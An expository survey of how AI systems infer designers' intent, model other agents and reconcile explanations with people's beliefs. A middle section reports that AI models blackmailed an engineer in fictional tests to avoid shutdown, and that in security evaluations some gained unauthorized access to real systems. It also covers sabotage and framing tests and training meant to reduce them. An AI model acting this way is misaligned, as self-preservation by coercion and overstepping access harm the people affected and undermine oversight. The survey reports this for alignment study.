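In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), the human takes a more active part. Human and robot play a game in which both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what that reward is, so both gain when the human teaches and the robot learns. In one example, they make paperclips, each worth θ to the human, and staples, each worth 1 − θ. The robot watches the human make two items, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52 and the robot starts with no information about it. Working alone,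 the human would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot would infer from this that θ is anywhere from 0.5 to 1 and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 0.04 less, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the human's best policy is not, in general, to act as if the robot weren't there.

### When no reward function will do

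Both methods assume that the human has a true reward function and that the system should find it. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, start one step earlier, with the outcomes a person wants. The person works out which reward function would lead to those outcomes, using their beliefs about the system. (Mechergui and Sreedharan call this person the user; in the terms used here, it is the designer.)

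They write D^R for the system's model without its rewards, and D^H for what the designer believes that model to be. The *expectation set* contains the outcomes the designer wants the system to reach or avoid. Each element has the form

⟨S, relation, k⟩

where S is a set of states, the relation is one of <, >, ≤, ≥ and =, and k is a number from 0 to 1. It limits how often the system should be in those states, with later visits counting for less. ⟨{lava}, =, 0⟩ means "never enter lava", and ⟨{target}, >, 0⟩ means "reach the target at some point". Nobody needs to have such a list in their head. The notation only has to be able to express what they expect.

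Designers could in principle give the system the list instead of a reward function. Mechergui and Sreedharan point out that the list might be far longer, and that people would leave out states they wrongly think impossible, such as the robot jumping onto the table.

A reward function is *human-sufficient* if every policy the designer thinks the system might choose under it would meet all the expectations in D^H. A human-sufficient reward function is *misspecified* if at least one policy that is optimal for the system breaks at least one expectation in D^R. This may happen because the designer has a false belief about the world or about what the system can do, or wrongly predicts which policy it would choose.

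Mechergui and Sreedharan show that a better reward function can't always fix this, using the example of a system with two switches. One switch leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, and the system can do nothing after pressing either. The designer has mistaken each switch for the other. Any reward function that looks right to the designer must favour the switch they believe is safe, so the system will press it and end up in the unsafe state. A reward function that favours the other switch would work, but the designer would reject it because they believe that switch leads to the unsafe state. So no reward function satisfies the expectations in both the designer's model and the accurate one.

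The proof depends on the designer being able to reward only the pressing of a switch, because rewards attach to actions and the system takes no action once it reaches an end state. If the designer could reward arrival at the safe state, the same reward function would work for both models, and the system would find the right switch by itself. The example therefore shows a problem with rewards that include the designer's idea of *how* to do the task. Such rewards are common in practice. Mechergui and Sreedharan cite earlier findings that people build solution strategies into their reward functions along with their goals.

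They take the theorem to rule out methods like inverse reward design, which look for a single reward function that fits both the intended and the actual environment. That conclusion is too strong in general, since one reward function often does fit both. But expectations carry over from one model to the other even when rewards don't. For example, the designer wants the safe state whichever switch leads to it.

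### Asking only when no policy fits

The system doesn't know the expectation set, so Mechergui and Sreedharan's algorithm infers it from the reward function. The algorithm handles two kinds of expectation: states the system must never enter and states it must visit. It assumes that the system knows D^H and that the designer expects the system to follow some optimal policy.

The system first finds the policies that are optimal in D^H. The designer was content with all of them, which narrows down what the designer can want:

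- If any of these policies visits a state, the designer can't have meant to forbid it. Only states that none of them visits may be forbidden.
- If any of these policies skips a state, the designer can't have required it. Only states that all of them visit may be required.

Checking every policy one by one would take too long, so the system uses *linear programming*, a standard way to maximize a weighted sum subject to constraints that are weighted sums themselves. Its variables x(s, a) are the frequencies with which a policy takes action *a* in state *s*. They have to be consistent with how the world works:

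total of x(s, a) over all actions = [1 if s is the start state, otherwise 0] + γ × frequency of arriving in s from other states

where γ, a number below 1, makes later visits count for less. To find out whether a state may be forbidden, the program looks for the optimal policy that visits it most. If even that policy never goes there, the state may be forbidden. To find out whether a state may be required, the program looks for an optimal policy that never visits it. If there is none, the state may be required.

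The system then switches to its own model, D^R, and looks for a policy that visits every state the designer might require and avoids every state the designer might forbid. If it finds one, it can act without asking questions, because the designer's actual expectations are among those the policy meets. If not, it finds the policy that breaks these constraints least and asks the designer about the states involved: "Do I need to avoid this?" or "Do I need to visit this?" Each answer confirms or removes a constraint, and the system tries again.

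In this example, the app's designer thinks the bridge is open, but it is closed. In the designer's model, every optimal route crosses the bridge to the hospital, and none uses the ring road. The app therefore lists the bridge and the hospital as possibly required and the ring road as possibly forbidden. With the bridge closed, no route meets all three constraints. Once the designer answers that only the hospital matters, the app takes the ring road. It doesn't have to tell the designer about the closure, so the designer may go on believing that the bridge is open.

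Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm on five kinds of grid task, each at four sizes. The table gives average results for the largest grids. The baseline is a modified version of inverse reward design.

| Task | What the designer gets wrong | Grid | Questions asked | Time | Expectations the baseline violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walkway | Doesn't know about a moving walkway | 11 × 11 | 14.3 | 139 s | 3.6 |
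| Obstacles | Where the obstacles are | 11 × 11 | 11.8 | 135 s | 6.0 |
| Four rooms | Which doors the robot may use | 12 × 12 | 4.4 | 225 s | 1.0 |
| Puddle | Where the types of terrain are | 11 × 11 | 2.4 | 133 s | 1.3 |
| Maze | Which paths are open | 9 × 9 | 7.5 | 35 s | 1.4 |

On the smallest grids, the system asked between 1.4 and 3 questions on average. That is low, because in the worst case it could ask about every state, which is more than a hundred questions on an 11 × 11 grid. An older method that also asks questions solved none of the problems within 30 minutes.

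The comparison with the baseline is weak evidence of how well the original inverse reward design method would do. Mechergui and Sreedharan left out the computationally demanding part of that method, the probabilities over reward functions. Their version gives a high reward to every possibly required state and a negative reward to every possibly forbidden state, and then plans. It can't ask questions, so the last column shows what happens when a system with the same lists of states has to guess.

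The algorithm itself, by contrast, guarantees that any policy it settles on violates no expectation. (As printed, its constraint for required states requires only a visiting frequency of at least zero, which every policy meets, so the guarantee needs a small positive number in place of zero.) This guarantee holds only if the system's copy of D^H is correct. Suppose the system wrongly thinks the designer knows that the fastest route passes a school. It will conclude that the designer doesn't mind, remove the school's street from its list of possibly forbidden states, and never ask about it. In the experiments, the system had the exact D^H, and the answers came from the correct list of expectations. Real designers may answer wrongly, especially about states they have never pictured.

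### Intent in written documents

The designers of language models state much of their intent in prose. Anthropic's "constitution" for its Claude models, for example, sets out how Claude should act and why. No document covers every situation, so a model's behavior in the others depends on what it learned in training.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied a case where this inference failed. In fictional tests, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Almost all of the models' harmlessness training had consisted of conversations without tools, but in the tests they acted on their own and had access to email. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the training had not covered such situations and that the models fell back on what they had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about AIs that behave badly.

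Researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of examples and measured how often it misbehaved, on average, in three tests of whether it would blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Training examples | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| The AI faces a similar temptation and declines | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more reasoning about its values | 30 million | about 3% |
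| The same, with more reasoning about its values | 85 million | about 1% |
| A *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice examples look least like the tests, because the user has the dilemma and the model takes no action. Yet training on them worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about temptations like those in the tests, and the model trained on them also did best on a broader audit for misaligned behaviour. The most important step in preparing the examples was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without that step, misbehaviour stayed at 19%.

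Inverse reward design suggests why explanations can help. An example of an AI declining to blackmail someone fits many possible intentions, from "never coerce people" to "don't use this engineer's secrets", because they all lead to the same action in the training examples. An explanation rules some of them out. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. The researchers trained models on documents about a written specification before the usual training on examples. Two models trained on identical examples could end up with different values if their specifications differed, so the examples alone had not settled what the designers meant.

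This is an interpretation, and Kutasov and colleagues say they can't fully explain several of their results. The rewritten answers may also just have been better. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs had a smaller effect, reducing the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. After such training, the models gave different answers to "what does Claude think?" and "what do you think?" They had learned what the designers wanted Claude to be like without fully applying it to themselves.

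Other results are less encouraging. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that a model's scores on realistic chat and agent tests depended little on whether it had trained on documents about aligned or misaligned AIs. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) wrote on behalf of Anthropic's interpretability team that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

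By then Claude models had also caused trouble outside fictional tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security evaluations, after a misconfigured test environment left them a way onto the internet. Anthropic blamed its own operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The incidents closely match the definition of misspecification in *Expectation Alignment*, because the environment had a way out that the evaluators hadn't planned for and the models took the task more literally than anyone intended.

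The two Anthropic publications are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues also found that training on near-copies of a test doesn't carry over to other situations, and that their better methods carried over further. But they measured this mostly on older models in a limited set of tests. Lindsey's December assessment came after the incidents on real systems, so it is the better guide to how widely such training carries over. Explaining the reasons for a rule helps a model apply it more widely, but designers can't yet count on the model to apply it everywhere they would.

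### Specifying less by modelling people better

A more ambitious proposal is to give AI systems a richer theory of mind, so that designers have less to specify. People can't write down everything they value, but a system that understood their beliefs, desires and emotions might infer what they left out.

The proposal would change how systems learn from human preferences. Typically, a person picks one of two answers, and a *reward model* learns to score similar answers higher. If a rater picks an answer with the wrong date for a battle because they believe that date is right, the reward model learns to favour the wrong date. A system that also modelled the rater's beliefs could infer that the rater wants the correct date but is mistaken about what it is. It could also detect when a preference depends on someone's mood or situation, whereas a reward model is usually fixed after training.

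The methods above give this idea some support. Alice's robot avoids lava even though she never mentioned it, and the app learns that the bridge doesn't matter by asking a question. In each case the system uses a model of the designer's beliefs to do work that the designer would otherwise have to do.

However, someone still has to supply the robot with a range of possible reward functions and the app with D^H. The rater's choice also has more than one possible explanation, since the rater may not care about dates and may have liked the friendlier tone. As with Harold at the locked library, one action is rarely enough to distinguish what a person believes from what they want. A system that attributes too many false beliefs to people could also dismiss any preference it was supposed to respect as a mistake.

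The proposal also assumes that systems misbehave because they don't understand what people want, but sometimes they do understand. In one of the blackmail tests, the model wrote that its plan "could be considered blackmail", and went ahead because its main goal was at stake. A better understanding of the engineer's feelings would not have prevented that, and might have made the threat more effective. So a richer theory of mind could let designers specify less for a system that already gives weight to their intent, but it doesn't make a system give weight to that intent in the first place.

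### When the inferred intent is wrong

A system that infers intent can also do worse than one that follows instructions. Inverse reward design can find the designer's true reward function only if something close to it is among the candidates. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if their robot saw terrain only as colour values, probably no weighted sum of those values would express what its designer wants. More evidence would then make the robot more confident in a wrong answer.

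Misjudging how someone communicates is another source of error. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) compares a literal robot, which assumes that the human is just doing the task, with a pedagogic robot, which assumes that the human is choosing actions to teach it. The paper proves that in any game where both sides share a payoff, a literal robot with a teaching human does better than a pedagogic robot with a human who isn't teaching.

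The office-supplies game shows how this happens. When θ is 0.52, the human only slightly prefers paperclips. A human who is teaching makes one of each item, and even a literal robot concludes that the human is nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. A human who isn't teaching makes two paperclips. A pedagogic robot assumes that someone nearly indifferent would have made one of each, so it infers a strong preference and makes 90 paperclips, worth only 46.8. The literal reading is therefore the safer default when a system can't tell whether a person is teaching.

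Wrong inferences are also harder for people to trace. If a literal system does something strange, its designer can look for the cause in the objective. But when a system departs from the objective because of what it thinks the designer meant, the cause is a guess the designer may never see, and reading the objective is no longer enough to predict the behaviour. A question such as "Do I need to avoid the ring road?" reveals what the system has inferred and lets the designer correct it before the system acts. However, the system in *Expectation Alignment* asks only when it can find no policy that fits, so a wrong guess stays hidden if it still leaves the system a workable policy.

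Even when an AI system correctly infers what its designer meant, the inference serves only the designer. The shopping recommender that Caglar and colleagues describe would sell more if it understood its designer perfectly, but its customers would be no better off unless someone told them what the designer wanted.

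## How an AI system models other agents

A navigation app can learn whether a bridge is closed by observing it, because the app's predictions don't affect the closure. Other traffic is harder to learn about because it can change in response to the app. Suppose the bridge has reopened and a rival app directs half the town's drivers. The rival's routes depend on where it predicts the first app's drivers will go. If the first app learns that the bridge is usually clear and sends all its drivers there, the rival may change its routes, making what the first app learned out of date.

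### Putting the other agent into the state

The simplest approach is to treat other agents as noise. A navigation app might assume that a bridge is jammed one morning in five, but it would have no model of what causes the jams, so it couldn't anticipate a change. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011; first published in 2005) instead includes the other agent in what the system is uncertain about. Its *interactive POMDP* extends the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) to settings with several agents. An agent's beliefs cover pairs (s, m), where s is a state of the world and m is a possible model of the other agent, including what that agent believes and wants.

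The other agent may also have beliefs about the first, so the nesting could go on forever, and nobody can compute infinitely nested beliefs exactly. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi therefore stop at a fixed depth. An agent at depth 0 has beliefs only about the world and treats other agents as noise. At depth 1 it also has beliefs about a depth-0 agent, at depth 2 about a depth-1 agent, and so on.

After agent *i* takes action aᵢ and observes oᵢ, it updates its belief *b* by

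b′(s′, m′) ∝ Σ b(s, m) × P(aⱼ | m) × P(s′ | s, aᵢ, aⱼ) × P(oᵢ | s′, aᵢ, aⱼ) × P(oⱼ | s′, aᵢ, aⱼ) × P(m′ | m, aⱼ, oⱼ)

The sum runs over the earlier states and models, and over everything the other agent *j* might have done (aⱼ) and observed (oⱼ). The first four factors cover what *i* believed before, what *j* would do under each model, how the world would change, and how well that change fits what *i* observed. The last two factors are new, and *i* uses them to work out what *j* probably observed and how *j* would have updated its beliefs as a result.

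Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi illustrate this with a game in which a tiger is behind one of two doors and a prize is behind the other. Each agent can open a door or listen for a growl, and an agent that listens hears the growl from the correct side 85% of the time. Suppose agent *i* has no idea where the tiger is and knows that agent *j* has no idea either. Opening a door would be too risky, so *i* predicts that *j* will listen. Then *i* also listens, and hears a growl from the left and no creaking door.

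| Tiger | *j*'s new belief | *i*'s probability before the growl | After the growl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Probably left | 42.5% | 72% |
| Left | Probably right | 7.5% | 13% |
| Right | Probably left | 7.5% | 2% |
| Right | Probably right | 42.5% | 13% |

One growl has made *i* 85% sure that the tiger is on the left and about 75% sure that *j* thinks so too. *j*'s belief matters because the tiger's position is reset at random whenever anyone opens a door, so *i* needs to know whether *j* is about to open one. If *i* hears a creak, it should disregard the earlier growls.

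### How the best action changes with depth

The tiger example stops at depth 1. For depth 2, suppose two apps each have to choose one route for all their drivers. The bridge takes 12 minutes with one app's traffic and 25 with both, while the ring road always takes 20.

| Depth | What the app expects the rival to do | Bridge | Ring road | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ignores the rival | 12 min | 20 min | Bridge |
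| 1 | Rival is at depth 0 and takes the bridge | 25 min | 20 min | Ring road |
| 2 | Rival is at depth 1 and takes the ring road | 12 min | 20 min | Bridge |

The best action switches with each level of reasoning. An app that is unsure how many levels its rival reasons through can weigh the possibilities. If *p* is the probability that the rival takes the bridge, the bridge takes 12 + 13*p* minutes on average, which is faster than the ring road as long as *p* is below about 62%.

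Each row also requires the calculation in the row above it, so computation increases rapidly with depth. With M candidate models at each level, planning at depth *l* means solving on the order of M^l planning problems. Ten candidates give roughly ten problems at depth 1, a hundred at depth 2 and a thousand at depth 3, and each problem is hard to solve. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) uses sampling to reduce the computation, but the resulting plans are only approximately optimal.

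Extra depth can also make things worse. A depth-2 app does well against a depth-1 rival, but if the rival is at depth 0, both send their drivers over the bridge and everyone takes 25 minutes. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested this with language-model agents in a similar game in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*. Two agents repeatedly chose between two options without communicating, and scored only when their choices differed. Pairs one level apart got the maximum of 75 points. All other pairings, including two agents at depth 2, averaged between 0 and 22. In a cooking game with a limit of 100 steps, pairs one level apart averaged 44 to 51 steps, while the others averaged 83.5 to 100.

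These games exaggerate the problem, since a single message between the agents could have solved the first one. But when agents can't exchange messages, it is useful to know how deeply a partner reasons. Mu and colleagues' adaptive agent models its partner at three depths of reasoning (0, 1 and 2) and relies on whichever model has predicted the partner best so far. GPT-5 made a similar adjustment in the games that Sohail and colleagues ran.

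### Learning the model from behaviour

All of these approaches require a person to specify the candidate models. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network, ToMnet, to form its own. ToMnet has three parts. A *character net* summarizes what kind of agent it is observing, based on the agent's past episodes. A *mental state net* summarizes the current episode so far. A *prediction net* combines the two summaries with the current scene to predict what the agent will do next.

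The best-known experiment is a false-belief test on a grid. The agents ToMnet observed could see only the 5 × 5 squares around them. Each had to visit a star before going to its favourite of four objects, and the objects sometimes swapped places when it reached the star. An agent that saw the swap stopped heading for the old location, while one that didn't see it went back to where the object used to be.

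ToMnet's input showed the whole grid, including every swap, but it still predicted that agents who had missed a swap would act on their outdated belief. It did so for agents it had not encountered before, even when its training had contained no swaps. It was less accurate about how far the agents could see, and predicted that distant changes would slightly affect their behaviour when they had no effect.

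The ToMnet experiment showed that a network can learn to separate what it knows from what another agent knows without anyone programming the distinction. But *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) cites the criticism that ToMnet needed 32 million samples to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old infant. ToMnet also only watched the other agents, which never reacted to it, so the experiment leaves out the difficulty posed by the rival app.

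*MetaMind* (Wang, Shelim and colleagues, 2026) uses no separate observer. It trains each agent to infer its own goals and beliefs from its own actions, and to check that the inferred goals and beliefs would reproduce those actions. The agent then applies the same inference to its teammates. Psychologists call this approach simulation theory, as Cuzzolin notes, and Sarah the chimpanzee may have taken the same shortcut.

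The researchers tested MetaMind on team battles in the video game StarCraft. On one of the harder maps, it won 80% of battles, against 72% for a system whose agents pooled information during training and 46% for one whose agents sent messages. On four of the easier maps, the system with pooled training was slightly ahead. The difference was larger when the researchers replaced one member of a trained team with an agent the others had not trained with. MetaMind then won about 63% of battles and the pooled system 26%. However, this was an easier test than a human teammate would be. The new agent came from another training run of the same kind of system, so the assumption that it reasoned like its teammates was close to true.

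### Stating a hypothesis and testing it

Language models can put a guess about another agent into words. Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, built an agent on GPT-4 that writes down hypotheses such as "this opponent always plays rock", uses each one to predict the opponent's next move, and scores it by

V ← V + 0.3 × (r − V)

where r is 1 if the prediction was right and −1 if it was wrong. The agent relies on a hypothesis once V passes 0.7. Starting from zero, that takes four correct predictions in a row, and a mistake straight afterwards drops V to 0.23, so the agent starts looking for a better explanation.

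Cross and colleagues compared it with three other GPT-4 agents and with two systems trained by reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error). The table gives the average reward in five of the 30 scenarios. Rewards aren't comparable between games.

| Game | Other player | Hypothetical Minds | Best other GPT-4 agent | Best trained system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors | Always plays rock | 50.5 | 17.9 | 1.2 |
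| Rock-paper-scissors | Counters your last move | 23.2 | 21.1 | 0.5 |
| Cooking | Skilled partner | 628.3 | 402.9 | 244.0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Copies your last move | 52.5 | 42.2 | 37.4 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperates, then betrays you | 20.9 | 28.4 | 38.3 |

The agent was very good at exploiting opponents with a fixed habit. The opponent in the table most like the rival app is the player that always countered the agent's last move. Against that player, the agent's lead over the next-best GPT-4 agent was well within the margin of error, with only five runs per scenario. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does best by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate, one of the trained systems earned the highest rewards overall. Cross and colleagues suggest that it simply moved around the map and collected resources more efficiently.

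### Cooperation as well as competition

The best recent evidence is that modelling others helps agents both compete and cooperate, which gives people more reason to want it in systems that work alongside them. In *ToM2Vec*, Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a small language model, Qwen3-8B, play together, and recorded ten of one copy's internal vectors while it reasoned about its next move. The other copy, which couldn't see that reasoning, learned to produce ten vectors pointing in the same directions. The training did not reward winning. After training, the agent first generates its ten vectors, then reasons and acts with them in its context.

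| Task | Untrained | Told to consider the others | Trained to describe a partner's reasoning in words | ToM2Vec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking together (score) | 94.7 | 96.4 | 97.6 | 106.7 |
| Six-party negotiation (deals reached) | 62% | 68% | 64% | 71% |
| Decoding a teammate's clues (wins) | 10.4% | 12.8% | 13.6% | 14.8% |
| Intercepting another team's clues (wins) | 87.4% | 88.2% | 93.0% | 93.5% |

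In the cooking game, an agent with access to its partner's actual intentions scored 117.7, so ToM2Vec closed about half the score gap between having no information about those intentions and having full information. It also worked with GPT-5.4, a partner it had not trained with. Mu and colleagues' adaptive method, which Sivakumaran and colleagues tested in the same kitchens, scored 98.9. In the negotiations, the parties did better on average than before, although the trained agent gained more than the average.

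Telling a model to think about its partner does much less, and in one of the three kitchens it lowered the score. Similarly, *Agentic Large Language Models* concludes that language models cooperate readily but coordinate poorly, and that neither larger models nor the usual reasoning aids reliably fix this. In *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the benefit of theory of mind depended on the model, the task and how the researchers added it. Predicting other agents sometimes led to a better division of resources, but a model could also make false assumptions about their intentions. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) adds that agents often fail to recognise when they should reason about others.

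### Does it favour defence?

AI agents increasingly deal with strangers, some of them hostile, and current models can put up little resistance to repeated attacks within one conversation. Modeling other agents could help an AI agent recognize a scam and then walk away or warn others, but an attacker could use the same ability to find out what its victim believes. Defenders arguably gain more, because recognizing a pattern is easier than keeping up a deception and adapting it as the victim responds.

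I̶t is a plausible argument for manipulation, but many attacks don't involve any deception.

In the table above, ToM2Vec improved the win rate of the interceptor, which only had to listen and infer, by 6.1 percentage points, compared with 4.4 for the team trying to communicate. A depth-1 defender that watches for suspicious behaviour is also vulnerable to a depth-2 attacker that has learned what the defender finds suspicious.

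Recognition is also harder when attackers are rare. Suppose one stranger in a thousand is hostile, and an agent spots 95% of hostile strangers but wrongly suspects 2% of honest ones. It will suspect about 21 honest strangers for every hostile one it catches. If it refused to deal with everyone it suspected, it would be a poor trading partner.

The scores from *Hypothetical Minds* don't support the argument either. A defender most needs to recognize an adversary that cooperates and then betrays it, and against that kind of player the agent earned less than all three of the other GPT-4 agents. It did better against players who betrayed it at first but could be persuaded to cooperate, because it punished them and then forgave them. This evidence is weak because it comes from one game and an old model, but that game is closer to a test of defence than rock-paper-scissors is.

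The claim that theory of mind favours defence is still a guess. Sivakumaran and colleagues improved one role at a time and left the other players untrained, so we can't tell from their results who would win if everyone improved. A proper test would give the same improvement to the attacker, then to the defender, then to both, and measure how often attacks succeed.

### What the user can see

Modelling other agents also makes a system harder for its user to understand. A person could dispute the hypotheses that Cross and colleagues' agent writes down, as Gena proposes, but not ToM2Vec's ten vectors. Yet the version trained to describe its partner's reasoning in words scored lower on all four tasks in the table. Designers may have to choose between an agent that coordinates well and one whose assumptions people can inspect.

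Likewise, a driver sent round by the ring road can't tell that the app expects the rival's traffic on the bridge.

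## The model reconciliation problem

The app could clear up the driver's confusion by mentioning the traffic on the rival route. But it also has thousands of other facts the driver lacks, such as the timing of every traffic light, so it needs a way to pick out the ones that matter.

In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) proposed one. They compared earlier work on explaining plans to a soliloquy, because the system justified its plan in terms of its own model and assumed that this would help the listener too. That assumption fails when the listener judges the plan by a different model. The app might correctly prove that no route in M^R beats the ring road's twenty minutes, but the proof would look wrong to a driver who thinks the bridge is clear and has a twelve-minute route in mind.

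A system can sometimes avoid the problem by choosing a plan that people expect, but that plan may be worse, and sometimes none exists. Chakraborti and colleagues studied the alternative, in which the system keeps its plan and corrects the person's model.

### Stating the problem

The *model reconciliation problem* consists of a plan and two models, ⟨π\*, ⟨M^R, M^H⟩⟩. The plan π\* is optimal in the system's model:

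C(π\*, M^R) = C\*(M^R)

C(π, M) is the cost of plan π in model M, and is infinite if π doesn't reach the goal there. C\*(M) is the lowest cost of any plan in M. An explanation is a set of model updates E that turns M^H into a revised model M̂, in which the plan is optimal too:

M̂ = M^H + E

C(π\*, M̂) = C\*(M̂)

*Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2021) gives this definition. The looser 2017 version also allowed updates that narrowed the gap between the plan's cost and the lowest possible cost without closing it.

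The plan has to be optimal in M̂ even when it is better than the person expected. Suppose a driver thinks a roundabout is blocked, so that the only way to the hospital takes forty minutes. The app suggests the ring road, which starts at that roundabout and takes twenty. Telling the driver that the roundabout is clear shows that the route is possible. But the road to the bridge starts there too, and if the driver thinks the bridge is open, that route now looks faster than the ring road, so the app also has to say that the bridge is closed.

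The definition covers the question "Why this plan?", which implicitly compares the plan with every other plan the person could think of. A person may instead ask "Why not that one?" about a particular alternative, which researchers call a *foil*. The plan then only has to be better than the foil in the revised model. If the driver asks "Why not the bridge?", the app can reply that the bridge is closed, even if the driver also believes in a fast ferry that doesn't exist. To answer "Why the ring road?", the app would also have to say that there is no such ferry.

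### A model as a list of statements

To search for updates, a program needs to break a model into parts that it can change one at a time. Chakraborti and colleagues turn each model into a set of short statements. The driver's model would include these:

- *init-has-bridge-open* (the bridge is open at the start)
- *goal-has-at-hospital* (the aim is to be at the hospital)
- *cross-has-precondition-bridge-open* (crossing requires an open bridge)
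- *cross-has-add-effect-at-hospital* (crossing gets the driver to the hospital)
- *cross-has-cost-8* (crossing takes eight minutes)

Another kind of statement specifies which facts an action makes false. The two models can therefore differ about the starting situation, the goal, or any action's preconditions, effects or cost.

A single update adds or removes one statement. The possible models form a space in which each update moves to a neighbouring model, and an explanation is a path that starts at M^H. If the two models have n differences, there are 2^n models to consider, because the system can mention or omit each difference.

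Each change to the human's model must bring it closer to M^R. The system may add a statement only if M^R contains it, and remove one only if M^R doesn't. Without this rule, the system could explain its plan with updates that are false according to its own model.

### The Fetch robot

The standard example is Fetch, a mobile robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, because otherwise it may topple over. It has to take a block from one place to another. Its model contains these actions, along with picking up and putting down the block:

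| Action | Robot's model | Person's model |
|---|---|---|
| Move | Needs a tucked arm and a lowered torso | Needs neither |
| Tuck | Tucks the arm and lowers the torso | Only tucks the arm |
| Crouch | Lowers the torso | Lowers the torso |

The robot plans to pick up the block, tuck, move and put the block down. No plan with fewer than these four actions works in the robot's model. The person expects the robot to pick up the block, move and put the block down, and sees no reason for the tuck.

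The models differ in three ways, which can be called the *arm rule* (moving needs a tucked arm), the *crouch rule* (moving needs a lowered torso) and the *tuck effect* (tucking also lowers the torso). The robot could mention any combination of them, which gives eight possible models:

| What the robot mentions | Best plan in the person's model | Cost | Cost of the robot's plan | Is the robot's plan optimal? |
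|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Pick up, move, put down | 3 | 4 | No |
| Arm rule | Pick up, tuck, move, put down | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| Crouch rule | Pick up, crouch, move, put down | 4 | Infinite | No |
| Tuck effect | Pick up, move, put down | 3 | 4 | No |
| Arm rule and crouch rule | Pick up, tuck, crouch, move, put down | 5 | Infinite | No |
| Arm rule and tuck effect | Pick up, tuck, move, put down | 4 | 4 | Yes |
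| Crouch rule and tuck effect | Pick up, tuck or crouch, move, put down | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| All three | Pick up, tuck, move, put down | 4 | 4 | Yes |

Explaining the arm rule alone is enough. Once the person knows that the robot can move only with its arm tucked, they can see that the three-action plan fails and that the robot's plan is the best one left.

But this explanation is fragile. Suppose the person later learns about the crouch rule, perhaps from the manual. They still don't know that tucking lowers the torso, so they now think the robot has to tuck *and* crouch, at a total cost of 5. The robot's plan leaves out the crouch, so in their model the robot can no longer move, even though everything they have learned is true.

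Chakraborti and colleagues give a more robust explanation, consisting of the crouch rule and the tuck effect. The robot's plan stays optimal even if the person then learns the arm rule. The table shows that the arm rule and the tuck effect work just as well together. This second pair also shows why the robot had to tuck, whereas the first leaves the person thinking that a plain crouch would have done equally well. Another advantage is that the robot could give the arm rule straight away and add the tuck effect only if the person asked about crouching.

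### Searching for the smallest explanation

The algorithm that finds the smallest explanation works outwards from M^H:

1. Put M^H in a queue, with a count of zero updates.
2. Take out the model with the fewest updates.
3. Find the cheapest plan in that model. If the system's plan costs the same, stop and return the updates made so far.
4. Otherwise, make a new model for each remaining difference by adding one missing statement or removing one wrong one. Put each new model in the queue, with a count one higher, unless the algorithm has already examined it.
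5. Go back to step 2.

The search always ends, because in the worst case it reaches M^R, where the plan is optimal by definition. No smaller explanation exists, because the algorithm has already tested every model with fewer updates.

For Fetch, the algorithm starts with the person's model, where the best plan costs 3 and the robot's plan costs 4. It then queues three models, each with one update. The crouch rule and the tuck effect each fail the test alone, but the arm rule passes, so the search ends after testing at most four of the eight models.

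Chakraborti and colleagues describe this as an A\* search, a common method that uses an estimate of the remaining distance to decide where to look next. Their version has little information to guide that choice. When several models have equally few updates, it first tries those whose latest change concerns an action in the system's plan or in the plan the person would now expect. This preference doesn't help for Fetch, because all three differences concern moving or tucking.

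The algorithm treats all updates as equally hard to take in unless designers rate some as harder than others. The number of updates is only a rough measure of how easy an explanation is to understand.

### Four kinds of explanation

Chakraborti and colleagues judge explanations by four properties. An explanation is *complete* if the plan is optimal in the revised model, and *concise* if it has few updates. It is *monotonic* if the plan stays optimal whatever other true differences the person learns about later. *Computability* is how easily the system can find it. These properties often conflict, and each of the following kinds of explanation gives up at least one:

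- A *plan patch explanation* lists every difference that concerns an action in the plan.
- A *model patch explanation* lists every difference between the two models.
- A *minimally complete explanation* is the smallest set of updates that makes the plan optimal.
- A *minimally monotonic explanation* is the smallest set that makes the plan optimal and keeps it so.

| Explanation | Updates for Fetch | Complete | Concise | Monotonic | Easy to compute |
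|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan patch | 3 | Not always | Fairly | No | Yes |
| Model patch | 3 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Minimally complete | 1 | Yes | Yes | Not always | No |
| Minimally monotonic | 2 | Yes | Fairly | Yes | No |

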